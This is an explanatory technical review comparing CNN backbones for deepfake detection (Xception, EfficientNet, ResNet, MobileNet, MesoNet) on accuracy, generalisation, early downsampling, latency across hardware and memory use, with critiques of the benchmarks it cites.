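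The teams also differed in much more than their networks. Seferbekov hid parts of the face during training so that the detector could not depend on any one of them, and the runner-up used a different augmentation method (a way of varying the training images). The ranking also changed with the test set. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the winner had been fourth on the public test set and the runner-up 37th.

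Meta reports 65.18% accuracy for the winner on the hidden videos, against 82.56% for the best entry on the public set. The winner's log loss was 0.4279, and e^−0.4279 is almost exactly 65.18%, so Meta may have converted the loss into a percentage instead of counting the videos classified correctly. The internet clips were hard for every entry. The best AUC on them was 0.734, and the third-placed entry had a higher loss on them than a program that always predicts 0.5.

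Later results for EfficientNet are mixed. Jiang and colleagues report that the team that won the DeeperForensics contest used EfficientNet-B0, B1 and B2, the smallest networks in the series, but also added five other public datasets to its training data. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* cites several datasets on which EfficientNet beat Xception and MesoNet. On another dataset, ForgeryNet, it did about as well as other ordinary CNNs while using fewer parameters.

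### Training every detector on the same data

A contest can't show whether a team won because of its network or its training data. Lin and colleagues therefore retrained 11 published detection methods on the same datasets. They used seven public datasets and treated three FaceForensics++ forgery methods as separate training sets, which made nine. Seven combinations of method and training set were impossible, mostly because the method needed information the dataset lacked, so they trained 92 models. They ran seven tests on each model, apparently including five kinds of image distortion, for a total of 644 experiments.

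Lin and colleagues tested each model first on new videos from its own training dataset, then on a hard mixed set of 976 fake and 2,348 real videos. The fakes came from at least 15 manipulation methods. They picked fakes that existing detectors had classified as real with high confidence and that fooled half of a panel of ten people. They took some from the public datasets and made others themselves.

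The table leaves out one method that is not a CNN. It gives average AUCs over the seven training sets other than DFDC and ForgeryNet, because two of the methods could not use them.

| Method | Backbone | AUC, familiar fakes | AUC, hard mixed set | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-attention | EfficientNet-B4 | 0.996 | 0.565 | 25.5 |
| Meso-4 | Four convolution layers | 0.992 | 0.548 | 5.1 |
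| MesoInception-4 | Two Inception modules, two convolution layers | 0.988 | 0.558 | 7.3 |
| Conv LSTM | Inception-v3 on 20 frames | 0.987 | 0.618 | 221.6 |
| Patch detector | Early part of Xception | 0.982 | 0.595 | 1.2 |
| Patch detector | Early part of ResNet-18 | 0.981 | 0.599 | 0.7 |
| Face X-ray | HRNet | 0.967 | 0.589 | 35.6 |
| Xception | Xception | 0.965 | 0.561 | 5.3 |
| FFD | Xception | 0.962 | 0.585 | 6.0 |
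| FWA | ResNet-50 | 0.670 | 0.525 | 101.2 |

On familiar fakes, nine of the ten methods averaged at least 0.96, and Meso-4 did better than Xception with a tiny fraction of its parameters. Lin and colleagues used the uncompressed version of FaceForensics++, on which small networks had also done well in 2019, so their finding conflicts less with the 2019 result than it appears to.

On the hard set, every method scored close to chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the methods show no significant overall difference under uniform conditions, and that none is best on every measure. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test was not sensitive enough to rule out real differences. They chose the hard fakes partly because detectors missed them, which pushes all scores towards 0.5. They also trained only one model for each combination of method and dataset, so nobody can tell how much the scores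 would change if a network were retrained.

The ranking of the networks depended on the training data. Meso-4 beat Xception on the hard set after training on five of the nine training sets. It scored 0.616 to Xception's 0.563 after training on DFDC, but 0.536 to Xception's 0.616 after training on one of the FaceForensics++ face-swapping methods. Scores for a single network also varied widely with the training data. The EfficientNet-B4 detector scored 0.520 after training on UADFV, a dataset with only 49 fake videos, and 0.747 after training on DFDC.

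The training method also affected accuracy. FFD uses the same Xception backbone as the plain detector but adds an attention layer that learns to mark the altered region of the face. This raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.995 on Celeb-DF but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.759 on DeeperForensics. Both changes are larger than most differences between backbones in the table.

FWA's poor scores are also weak evidence against ResNet-50. FWA creates its own fake examples by blurring and warping real faces. Lin and colleagues suspect that the quality of these examples determines how well FWA works, because it scored 0.991 on one dataset and 0.500 on another.

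Lin and colleagues gave every detector the same data but kept each one's original training recipe, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. They also could not fully reproduce Xception's published result. Their version reached 96.7% accuracy on one FaceForensics++ forgery method, compared with 99.59% in the original paper. Xception may therefore be better than its place in their table suggests.

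The EfficientNet-B4 detector did have a clear lead on the two datasets that the table leaves out. On familiar fakes from DFDC, its AUC was 0.990, compared with 0.938 for Meso-4 and 0.797 for Xception. On ForgeryNet, the AUCs were 0.801, 0.712 and 0.644, in the same order. The differences seem real, but the EfficientNet-B4 detector also has extra attention modules, so the backbone may not explain all of its lead.

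The patch detectors gave the most surprising results. Each uses only the first few blocks of ResNet-18 or Xception, trained to score small patches of the face, and averages the patch scores. On the hard set, the shortened Xception scored 0.595 and the full one 0.561, although the shortened version has 0.19 million parameters instead of 20.8 million and ran more than four times as fast. The shortened ResNet-18 scored slightly higher than the shortened Xception and ran faster.

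Lin and colleagues infer that different forgery methods leave similar traces in low-level features, the simple patterns of texture and edges that early layers detect. If so, the later layers may mostly learn details specific to the training fakes. However, the shortened networks were also trained on labels for individual patches, which may explain part of their advantage. An AUC of 0.6 is also too low for practical use.

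### Changing only the size of the network

ResNet comes in several depths, so researchers can change the number of layers while keeping the rest of the design similar. In *Unlocking the Potential of Lightweight Quantized Models for Deepfake Detection*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared versions with 23, 34 and 50 layers. They followed the training method of *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), which uses images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. The training images show many kinds of object, and only some of the test images are faces.

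All three networks classified 99.9% of familiar images correctly. On images from other generators, accuracy rose from 77.6% with 23 layers to 80.0% with 34, but was 79.4% with 50. Tao and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so even the 2.4-point gap between the shallowest and the best network could be partly due to chance. They took the result as a reason to build a much smaller, low-precision detector.

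In the same study, changing the input affected accuracy more than depth did. Replacing ordinary colour images with a representation of how each pixel relates to its neighbours raised the 23-layer network's accuracy on unfamiliar generators by at least seven points. This representation removes most of the picture's content but keeps the traces left when a generator enlarges a small image.

For faces, Khan and Dang-Nguyen's 2023 study *Deepfake Detection* comes closer to an equal comparison than most. They trained Xception, EfficientNet-B7 and Res2Net-101, a ResNet variant, with the same learning rate, number of passes over the data and 224×224 crops. On FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of face swaps and lip-synced videos, the three networks reached 99.85%, 99.83% and 99.93% accuracy without augmentation, or about six, seven and three errors in 4,000 test images. With augmentation, they made about three,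 fifteen and one.

These scores are too close to 100% to rank the networks. When Khan and Dang-Nguyen tested the same models on three other datasets, almost all of them had accuracy close to random guessing. Using identical settings for every network can also make the comparison unfair. A learning rate that suits one network may slow another's training, and 224-pixel crops are much smaller than the 600-pixel images for which EfficientNet-B7 was designed.

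Changing the fakes affects accuracy much more than any of these changes in size, as Xception's steep drop in the DF40 tests by Yan and colleagues shows.

### Recent head-to-head studies

Several recent studies still report a clear winner, usually Xception. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Deepfake Detection Models* has the largest gaps. The networks in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Deepfake Detection Models* (2025) include VGG16, an older design that stacks ordinary 3×3 convolutions without shortcuts. On 30,000 frames from DFDC, the results were:

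| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 89.2 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 85.5 | 0.90 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.2 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.8 | 0.81 |

Xception's 16-point lead over ResNet-50 is too large to attribute to the size of the test set. But the networks were also trained differently. Xception received 299×299 crops, while VGG16 and ResNet received 224×224. ResNet's learning rate was half that of the other two, and the batch sizes were 32 for Xception, 16 for ResNet and 8 for VGG16. ResNet's validation error fluctuated during training and ended at nearly twice Xception's, which suggests that its training went badly.

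The researchers also kept the early layers fixed at their ImageNet weights and trained only the later ones. Their experiment therefore partly measures how useful each network's existing object-recognition features are for finding fakes. A network might rank differently if its early layers were also trained on faces.

The study reports that all differences between the networks are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Such a test can show that one trained model did better than another on these frames. To show that the architecture caused the difference, the researchers would have to train each network several times from different random starting points, which they do not describe doing. The frames are also not independent, because each video supplied up to 50 of them.

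A smaller study, *Comparison of ResNet, EfficientNet, and Xception architectures for deepfake detection* (Lipianina-Honcharenko, Telka and Melnyk, 2024), gives only weak support for the same order. It reports 87.7% accuracy for Xception, 81.5% for EfficientNet-B0 and 81.0% for ResNet-50, but its data consisted of 420 fake samples and 60 real ones. A program that always answered "fake" would be right on 87.5% of them, almost exactly Xception's score.

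The results for each class are more informative. ResNet-50 recognised none of the real samples, while EfficientNet-B0 and Xception each recognised half. EfficientNet-B0 also caught 86% of the fakes, and Xception caught 93%. If real and fake samples counted equally, Xception would score about 72%, EfficientNet-B0 68% and ResNet-50 below 50%. The test set had at most 60 real samples, so the gap between Xception and EfficientNet-B0 could easily be due to chance. ResNet-50's failure on real samples suggests a problem with the unbalanced training data, which the researchers name as a likely cause.

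Xception's lead disappears in *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021). On 400 DFDC videos, VGG16 reached 96.75% accuracy, and Inception-v3 and Xception both reached 96.25%. The half-point gap is only two videos, and in a test of this size, sampling alone typically shifts an accuracy near 96% by about one point. By log loss, however, Xception was best at 0.101 and VGG16 was worst at 0.135.

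Very shallow networks do worse in some of these comparisons. *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation on the DeepFake Detection* (2020) tested three architectures on three datasets. EfficientNet-B4 had the lowest log loss on Celeb-DF, and the researchers judged shallow networks unsuitable for the task. Better preparation of the training faces lowered the log loss in almost every case, by 5 to 11% in one set of comparisons.

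The top entries in recent contests no longer rely on a single standard CNN. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, the report on a contest with 337 participants, credits the best results to large pretrained models, combinations of networks, and training on deliberately degraded images.

### Early downsampling

Most differences between backbones are hard to trace to a particular part of the design. Early downsampling is an exception, because there is a clear reason why it should hurt a detector. Standard backbones halve the height and width of the image in their first layer by using a stride of two, which means the filter moves two pixels at a time instead of one. This saves a lot of computation and does little harm in object recognition, since a dog is still recognisable at half the resolution.

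Traces of generated images can be much finer. Many generators build a small image first and then enlarge it, which leaves a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. The following row of pixels has such a pattern, and two simple filters process it with a stride of two:

```
pixels               10  14  10  14  10  14  10  14

filter ( ½  ½ )        12      12      12      12
filter (-1  1 )         4       4       4       4
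```

The first filter averages neighbouring pixels, so its output is the same as for a flat grey area with the value 12, and no later layer can recover the pattern. The second filter preserves some evidence of it. A first layer with a stride of two therefore preserves fine traces only if its filters happen to respond to them, and training on ImageNet photographs does not push filters towards doing so. Without downsampling, the layer also keeps the outputs at the positions in between, which may help later layers detect the pattern.

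Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, tested this on a ResNet-50 detector. They took the idea from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, where one successful network does no downsampling in its first seven layers. They trained the original ResNet-50 and a version without the first downsampling step on 362,000 real images and as many from ProGAN. They then tested both mainly on other GANs. Some of the results (accuracy in %):

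| Generator and content | Standard ResNet-50 | No early downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, objects (familiar) | 99.3 | 94.7 |
| BigGAN, objects | 59.2 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN, faces | 84.3 | 94.5 |
| RelGAN, faces | 63.6 | 92.8 |
| StyleGAN2, faces at 1024×1024 | 73.2 | 96.9 |

On average, the change raised accuracy by about 15 points. It lowered accuracy on ProGAN, the familiar generator, so testing only on ProGAN would have made the standard network look better. Gragnaniello and colleagues also compared the detectors when each wrongly flagged 5% of real images. The share of BigGAN fakes caught rose from 45% to 92%, so the gain did not come merely from a better-placed threshold.

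They also modified Xception and EfficientNet-B4 to keep the full resolution at the start, but chose the ResNet-50 version as the best variant. ResNet-50 usually comes last in head-to-head studies, but with this change it was at least competitive with the other two. Accuracy also depended on the training data. When they trained the modified ResNet-50 on StyleGAN2 images instead, average accuracy rose above 97%, although accuracy on images from one generator of outdoor and indoor scenes fell from 93.6% to 90.8%.

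The drawback is the extra computation. For a 224×224 image, ResNet-50's first layer has 7×7 filters, three input channels, 64 output channels and a 112×112 output. Its multiply-adds are:

```
with stride 2      7² × 3 × 64 × 112 × 112  =  118 million
with stride 1      7² × 3 × 64 × 224 × 224  =  472 million
```

The next layer now receives a map twice as high and twice as wide, so it also needs four times as many multiply-adds, as does every later convolution. The whole network therefore needs about as many as the standard ResNet-50 does for an image with sides twice as long. The model file stays the same size, but the activations take up about four times as much memory.

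This calculation assumes only one halving is removed. ResNet-50 halves the image again right after its first convolution, in a pooling step that keeps the largest value from each small neighbourhood. Removing both halvings would multiply the computation by about 16.

Changing the backbone can't restore detail lost when images are shrunk. Gragnaniello and colleagues found that halving the size of images had "catastrophic effects" on detection. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* describes a similar test on 2,000 real and StyleGAN-generated faces of 1024×1024 pixels. When the researchers cut a 224×224 square from the centre of each picture, their ResNet-50 detector classified 83.6% correctly. When they first shrank each picture to 256 pixels, accuracy fell to 74.9%, even though the input then included most of the face.

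Many deepfake detectors shrink large face crops to 224 or 299 pixels before passing them to the backbone, so they would probably gain less from removing early downsampling. The large gains also came from entirely GAN-generated images. In face-swap videos, compression may already have removed the pixel-level pattern.

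## Which architectures run fastest?

MobileNets are usually the fastest of the standard backbones, but how much faster depends on the processor. On a phone's CPU, running time roughly follows the number of multiply-adds, so MobileNets have a large advantage. On a large graphics card, ResNet-50 takes only slightly longer than MobileNetV2, although it needs 14 times as many multiply-adds. EfficientNets tend to be slower than expected from their multiply-add counts. Xception takes almost twice as long as ResNet-50 when each runs at its native input size.

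### Arithmetic and data movement

In the roofline model, a layer takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. A layer is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the data movement does. Cutting multiply-adds speeds up a compute-bound layer but has little effect on a memory-bound one.

Which limit applies depends on how many multiply-adds a layer performs for each number it moves. In the earlier 28×28 example, with 256 channels and 3×3 filters, the input and the output each contain 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 numbers, so the ratios are:

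```
              multiply-adds   numbers moved                        ratio
standard        462,422,016   401,408 + 589,824 weights = 991,232    467
depthwise         1,806,336   401,408 +   2,304 weights = 403,712    4.5
pointwise        51,380,224   401,408 +  65,536 weights = 466,944    110
```

The depthwise and pointwise steps together need 8.7 times fewer multiply-adds than the standard convolution, but they read and write only 12% fewer numbers. Although they have far fewer weights, the processor has to write an extra map after the depthwise step and read it back for the pointwise step.

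How much time this saves depends on the chip. Suppose a small CPU can do 100 billion multiply-adds per second and move 20 gigabytes per second. An accelerator, a chip built for neural networks, does 10 trillion multiply-adds and moves 100 gigabytes. It has 100 times the arithmetic of the CPU but only five times the memory speed. With four bytes per number, the layer would take the following times, in microseconds:

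| Operation | Small CPU | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | 4,624 | 46 |
| Depthwise step | 81 | 16 |
| Pointwise step | 514 | 19 |
| Both separable steps | 595 | 35 |

On the CPU, the separable layer is 7.8 times faster than the standard one, close to the ratio of their multiply-adds. On the accelerator, it is only 1.3 times faster. The depthwise step takes almost half of the separable layer's time on the accelerator, although it does less than 4% of the layer's arithmetic.

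The break-even point between the two limits, which Qin and colleagues call the ridge point, is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory speed. It is 5 multiply-adds per byte for the CPU in this example and 100 for the accelerator. The pointwise step performs about 27 per byte, so it is compute-bound on the CPU and memory-bound on the accelerator. Qin and colleagues checked their networks at ridge points from 0 to 500 when they designed MobileNetV4.

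Among other things, this calculation leaves out the fast memory next to a real chip's arithmetic units, which can hold some intermediate results and so helps the separable layer. The model also assumes perfect software. Qin and colleagues warn that methods with complicated memory access, such as pruning, look much better in the model than on a real device.

### Phones

Qin and colleagues timed MobileNets and several competitors on a range of phones. The table gives median latencies in milliseconds. The EdgeTPU is Google's neural network accelerator, and the iPhone figures are for Apple's equivalent, the Neural Engine.

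| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Pixel 6 CPU | Pixel 8 EdgeTPU | iPhone 13 | Samsung S23 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV4-Conv-S | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| FastViT-T8 | 0.7 | 49.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 24.7 |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-L | 5.9 | 59.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 13.2 |

The large MobileNetV4 needs about 30 times as many multiply-adds as the small one. It takes 25 times as long on the Pixel 6 CPU but only 3.4 times as long on the EdgeTPU. Developers running a detector on an accelerator can therefore use a much bigger network than they would expect from the operation counts.

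MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2 show the same effect on a smaller scale. MobileNetV1 needs twice as many multiply-adds because it lacks the narrow connections between blocks that MobileNetV2 introduced. It is 22% slower on the Pixel 6 CPU, equally fast on the iPhone and 16% faster on the Samsung GPU. With modern training, the two have about the same accuracy on ImageNet, so MobileNetV1 is at least as good a choice on some phones.

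FastViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention, is optimised for Apple's Neural Engine, where it is as fast as MobileNetV2. On the Pixel 6 CPU it takes ten times as long as MobileNetV2, although it needs little more than twice the arithmetic. It doesn't run on the Pixel 4's signal processor.

Separable convolutions also need good software to be fast on a CPU. Zhang, Lo and Lu (2020) found in *High Performance Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions on Mobile Devices* that existing code for both the depthwise and pointwise steps made poor use of additional cores on ARM processors, the type in most phones. An eight-core phone may therefore run a MobileNet much less than eight times as fast as a single-core phone.

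More recent evidence on software support comes from depth estimation, the task of working out how far away things are in a picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Scaffolding*, timed several small networks on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip and on an iPhone 12. They used 640×192 images and 32-bit numbers, and averaged 200 runs after 50 warm-up runs. Four of the networks were:

| Network | Main operations | FLOPs (billions) | MacBook Air (ms) | iPhone 12 (ms) |
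|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | ResNet-18 convolutions | 8.0 | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| PuriLight | Includes frequency analysis | 7.1 | 37.3 | 60.6 |
| Lite-Mono | Convolutions and attention | 5.0 | 18.3 | 41.7 |
| ReForgeDepth | Convolutions and attention | 3.6 | 17.3 | 29.8 |

On the iPhone, the ResNet-18 network takes almost exactly as long as ReForgeDepth, although it needs 2.2 times as many operations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its plain convolutions, which phone software handles very well. PuriLight needs fewer operations than the ResNet-18 network but takes twice as long, and they attribute this to poor support for its frequency operations. Lite-Mono is faster than the ResNet-18 network on the laptop but slower on the iPhone.

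These networks produce a depth value for every pixel, so their times don't carry over to deepfake detectors. Detectors probably share the problem with unusual operations, because many add a frequency branch to a standard backbone. Apple's Neural Engine computes in 16 bits, so these 32-bit networks probably ran on the CPU or GPU. Their speed ranking could change again on the Neural Engine.

### Server processors and graphics cards

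Keras publishes running times for its pretrained networks. According to a copy of the documentation on CoCalc, these were measured on a 92-core AMD EPYC server processor and an Nvidia A100 graphics card, with a batch size of 32. VGG19 is a deeper version of VGG16. The multiply-adds are for each network's native input size.

| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | CPU (ms) | A100 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
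| MobileNetV2 | 0.30 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.39 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.09 | 58.2 | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.39 | 308.3 | 15.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 5.71 | 42.2 | 6.9 |
| Xception | 8.40 | 109.4 | 8.1 |
| VGG-19 | 19.6 | 84.8 | 4.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 37.75 | 1,578.9 | 61.6 |

The documentation gives these times "per inference step" but doesn't specify whether a step is one image or a batch of 32. It is probably one image. For VGG-19, processing 32 images in 4.4 milliseconds would require about 143 trillion multiply-adds per second, or 91% of the A100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Real programs rarely get near that.

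On the A100, VGG-19 takes only 16% longer than MobileNetV2, despite needing 65 times as many multiply-adds. One reason is that a graphics card needs a few microseconds to start each operation, even a small one. By Keras's count, which includes steps such as normalisation, MobileNetV2 has 105 layers. VGG-19 has 19, and each is large enough to use more of the card.

EfficientNet has the same problem, and its squeeze-and-excitation modules add more small steps. EfficientNet-B0 needs a tenth of ResNet-50's multiply-adds but is slightly slower on the A100. B4 needs about as many multiply-adds as ResNet-50 but takes 3.3 times as long on the A100 and 5.3 times as long on the CPU. EfficientNet's blocks come from a network for phones, but the CPU in this test is a 92-core server processor. It has far more arithmetic power than a phone's CPU, so it is more likely to spend its time waiting for memory.

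Xception also uses separable convolutions, but its feature maps have many channels, so its pointwise convolutions need many operations. It needs about twice as many multiply-adds as ResNet-50 and takes 1.9 times as long on the CPU and 1.8 times as long on the A100, so its operation count predicts its relative speed fairly well. Inception-v3 is faster than ResNet-50 on the CPU but slower on the A100. Its parallel branches may be part of the reason, since Qin and colleagues found that designs with several paths can be inefficient even when they need few multiply-adds.

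EfficientNet-B4 takes 1.9 times as long as Xception on the A100, but the B4 detector that Lin and colleagues timed took almost five times as long. They used a different card and software, but the detector's extra attention modules probably account for some of the difference. A backbone's running time is therefore only a minimum for a detector that adds parts to it.

### Batch size, software and precision

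Processing several images together lets the processor fetch each weight once and use it for the whole batch. In the 28×28 example, a batch of 32 raises the standard convolution from 467 to 1,101 multiply-adds per number moved. The pointwise step rises from 110 to 127, and the depthwise step only from 4.47 to 4.50. The depthwise step has almost no weights to share, so it stays memory-bound even with batching.

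Late layers gain more, because they have small maps and many weights. MobileNetV2's last convolution turns 320 channels into 1,280 on a 7×7 map:

```
one image    20.1 million multiply-adds /   488,000 numbers  =   41
batch of 32   642 million multiply-adds / 2,918,400 numbers  =  220
```

Processing images in batches gives a large graphics card enough work to fill its processors, and it spreads the time needed to start each operation over many images. Small networks benefit most, because a single image leaves most of the card idle. A MobileNet's speed advantage over ResNet-50 may therefore be small when images are processed one at a time and much larger when a backlog of uploads is processed in batches.

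Software can change the ranking too. A compiler can merge several small steps into one, so that the GPU starts fewer operations and moves fewer intermediate results. *XLA Compatibility of Vision Models in Keras* (Paul, Thakur and Rakshit) describes a 2023 benchmark of Keras networks with one such compiler, XLA. In the results listed in Ecosyste.ms' *keras-xla-benchmarks*, Xception processed 794 images per second on an A100 and EfficientNet-B3 processed 578, at almost the same input size. Xception was 37% faster while doing 4.5 times as many multiply-adds. Keras's own timings are much closer, at 8.1 milliseconds for Xception and 8.8 for EfficientNet-B3.

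Compiling speeds up some networks more than others. Hugging Face reports times for single images on an A100 with and without torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. Compiling cut the time for a ResNet from 6.5 to 4.1 milliseconds, but only from 10.4 to 10.2 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with large depthwise filters. ConvNeXt therefore took 1.6 times as long as the ResNet without the compiler and 2.5 times as long with it.

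Lower precision reduces the number of bytes to move and lets many chips do more arithmetic per second. NVIDIA reports that one V100 card trained an EfficientNet at 79 images per second in 32-bit arithmetic and 211 in mixed precision, which uses 16 bits for much of the work. This made training 2.7 times as fast without changing the architecture, though the gain in inference may differ. Quantisation to 8 bits can increase speed further on chips that support it.

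### Timings of deepfake detectors

Published timings of deepfake detectors are often less reliable than these general benchmarks. In an early study, *Deep Fake Detection*, Pashine, Mandiya and colleagues (2021) compared four networks on 128×128 face images. They used a computer with an eighth-generation Intel i7 processor and a GTX 1050 Ti graphics card, and also tried TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks.

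| Network | Accuracy (%) | CPU (ms) | GPU (ms) | With TensorRT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 72.4 | 194 | 181 | 65 |
| VGG-19 | 73.3 | 302 | 254 | 114 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.1 | 1,978 | 1,142 | 789 |
| Xception | 76.0 | 1,080 | 1,002 | 976 |

In this test, ResNet-50 took 6.5 times as long as VGG-19 on the CPU, although it needs about a fifth of the multiply-adds and is the faster of the two in Keras's CPU timings. The absolute times are also suspicious. At 128 pixels, ResNet-50 needs about 1.3 billion multiply-adds, which a GTX 1050 Ti could in theory finish in little more than a millisecond. Even inefficient code shouldn't take a thousand times as long.

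The most likely explanation is that the timings included one-off work, such as loading the network or preparing the graphics card for its first image. That would also explain why MesoNet and Xception ran only 7% faster on the graphics card. Pashine and colleagues nevertheless used the results to recommend VGG-19 for low- to medium-end hardware. The Keras figures don't support this advice, since VGG-19 is slower than ResNet-50 on the server CPU and has more than five times as many parameters.

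Fixed costs also seem to dominate a more careful study of medical deepfakes. Alsabbagh and Al-Kadi (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Medical Image Deepfakes*, trained 13 networks to recognise CT scans in which a generator had added or removed signs of cancer. They used 512×512 images, a batch size of 8 and an Nvidia T4 card in Google's Colab service, and timed ten inference steps per network. Some of the results, with the spread over the ten runs:

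| Network | Parameters (millions) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 3.6 | 325 ± 45 |
| ResNet-50 (version 2) | 24.7 | 368 ± 87 |
| Inception-v3 | 23.0 | 381 ± 87 |
| Xception | 22.0 | 395 ± 77 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 18.7 | 443 ± 53 |
| VGG-19 | 20.4 | 490 ± 45 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.3 | 582 ± 19 |

Alsabbagh and Al-Kadi call MobileNetV3-Large the fastest, but its lead over ResNet-50 is uncertain. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 43-millisecond difference has a standard error of about 31 milliseconds, so it could easily be due to chance. VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Tiny were clearly slower than MobileNetV3-Large.

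The times are also too similar for networks that do such different amounts of arithmetic. For a batch of eight images at this size, MobileNetV3-Large needs about 9 billion multiply-adds and ResNet-50 about 170 billion, which would take roughly 2 and 42 milliseconds at the T4's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Both measured times are above 300 milliseconds, so the program probably spent most of each step on other work, such as preparing the data and starting its prediction routine. Without that overhead, MobileNetV3-Large might have a much larger lead.

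At the other extreme, *Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* (Sen, Laurie and Hasan, 2026) reports a detector that takes a fraction of a millisecond per image. The network, AdaGate-DF, has one branch for the colour image and one for its frequencies. A small gate sets how much of the network runs, based on properties such as blur and compression. Good images exit after a few layers, while poor ones go through the whole network.

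On an Nvidia L40 card with 224×224 images, AdaGate-DF took 0.14 milliseconds per image on Celeb-DF and 0.25 on FaceForensics++. Its gate may have sent more of the FaceForensics++ images through the full network. In an ordinary CNN, every image of the same size goes through the same layers, so such a difference would be a sign of a measurement problem. Sen and colleagues leave it to future work to time the detectors under a "unified hardware protocol" and to measure how many images take each route through AdaGate-DF. Until they measure the routes, nobody can predict the detector's speed on a third dataset.

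The figures are also a poor guide to latency, the time one image has to wait for a result. Sen and colleagues list a batch size of 32 for their experiments. If they also used it for the timing, 0.14 milliseconds per image reflects a throughput of about 7,000 images per second, and each image waited about 4.5 milliseconds for its whole batch to finish.

The fast detector didn't work on FaceForensics++. It labelled every test image fake, which gave 85.7% accuracy because about six in seven images were fake, and its AUC was 0.516. On Celeb-DF, its AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.971 when every image went through the full network. The lightweight CNN ShuffleNetV2 reached 0.999 on the same dataset, but with higher latency.

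### What a fair timing must state

Two timings are comparable only if they measure the same work on similar equipment. Descriptions such as "runs on a GPU" or "real time on mobile" are too vague to establish that. For example, *Robust deepfake detection through the AI-Guard mobile app* (2026) describes "real-time mobile inference", but the app reaches its networks through a REST API, which programs normally use to contact a server. A time measured that way depends on the server and the connection as well as the neural network, so it doesn't show how fast the detector would run on the phone itself.

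The Eclipse Foundation describes its tests of software for small devices in much better detail. For the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, it lists the processor, its typical clock speed of 1.5 GHz, the operating system and the version of each program, and says that everything ran on one CPU thread. The versions matter because software keeps improving. NVIDIA, for example, warns that its published EfficientNet timings may not reflect its latest release.

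A fair timing of a deepfake detector should state:

- the exact processor, the number of threads and the software versions
- the input size, batch size and numerical precision
- whether the result is a latency or a time per image calculated from throughput
- the number of warm-up runs and timed runs, and the spread of the results
- which steps the timer covered, such as video decoding, face detection, resizing and any frequency transform
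- the accuracy of the same model at the same settings
- for a network with several routes, the share of images that took each one

For a plain backbone, one sentence can give most of the test conditions: "We ran ResNet-50 without face detection on 224×224 input, with batch size 1 and 32-bit precision, on one thread of a Raspberry Pi 4 at 1.5 GHz using ONNX Runtime 1.16.3, and report the median and range of 200 runs after 50 warm-up runs."

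## How much memory do they need, and how far can they be compressed?

At 32-bit precision, a ResNet-50 detector needs about 110 megabytes of memory to process one face crop, and a MobileNetV2 detector needs about 20 megabytes, not counting the software that runs them. Researchers have shrunk large detectors to a tenth of their size while keeping most of their accuracy. Small networks such as MobileNet and MesoNet lose much more accuracy when compressed the same way.

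### Weights, activations and the runtime

A running detector needs memory for its weights, its activations and the software that executes the network (the runtime). The memory for weights is the easiest to calculate. At four bytes each, ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters take up 102 megabytes and MobileNetV2's 3.5 million take up 14 megabytes.

Activations come and go. A layer needs its input and its output in memory at the same time, but the program can discard the input as soon as no later step needs it. The figure that matters is therefore the largest set of activations that must exist at once. For one 224×224 image, the peaks are:

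```
ResNet-50, last convolution of a block in the first stage
  block input, kept for the shortcut    56 ×  56 × 256  =    802,816
  input to the convolution              56 ×  56 ×  64  =    200,704
  output                                56 ×  56 × 256  =    802,816
  total                                 1,806,336 numbers  =  7.2 MB

MobileNetV2, depthwise convolution in the second block
  input                                112 × 112 ×  96  =  1,204,224
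  output                                56 ×  56 ×  96  =    301,056
  total                                 1,505,280 numbers  =  6.0 MB
```

ResNet-50 has seven times as many weights as MobileNetV2, but its activations need only 20% more memory. MobileNetV2 saves weights by using depthwise convolutions, but its activation memory peaks when it expands 16 channels to 96 while the image is still 112 pixels wide. A program could reduce this peak by expanding and filtering a few channels at a time, because the depthwise step treats each channel separately.

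Batch size and resolution change the activations but not the weights:

| Memory (MB) | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 102 | 14 |
| Activations, one image at 224 pixels | 7 | 6 |
| Activations, one image at 448 pixels | 29 | 24 |
| Activations, 32 images at 224 pixels | 231 | 193 |

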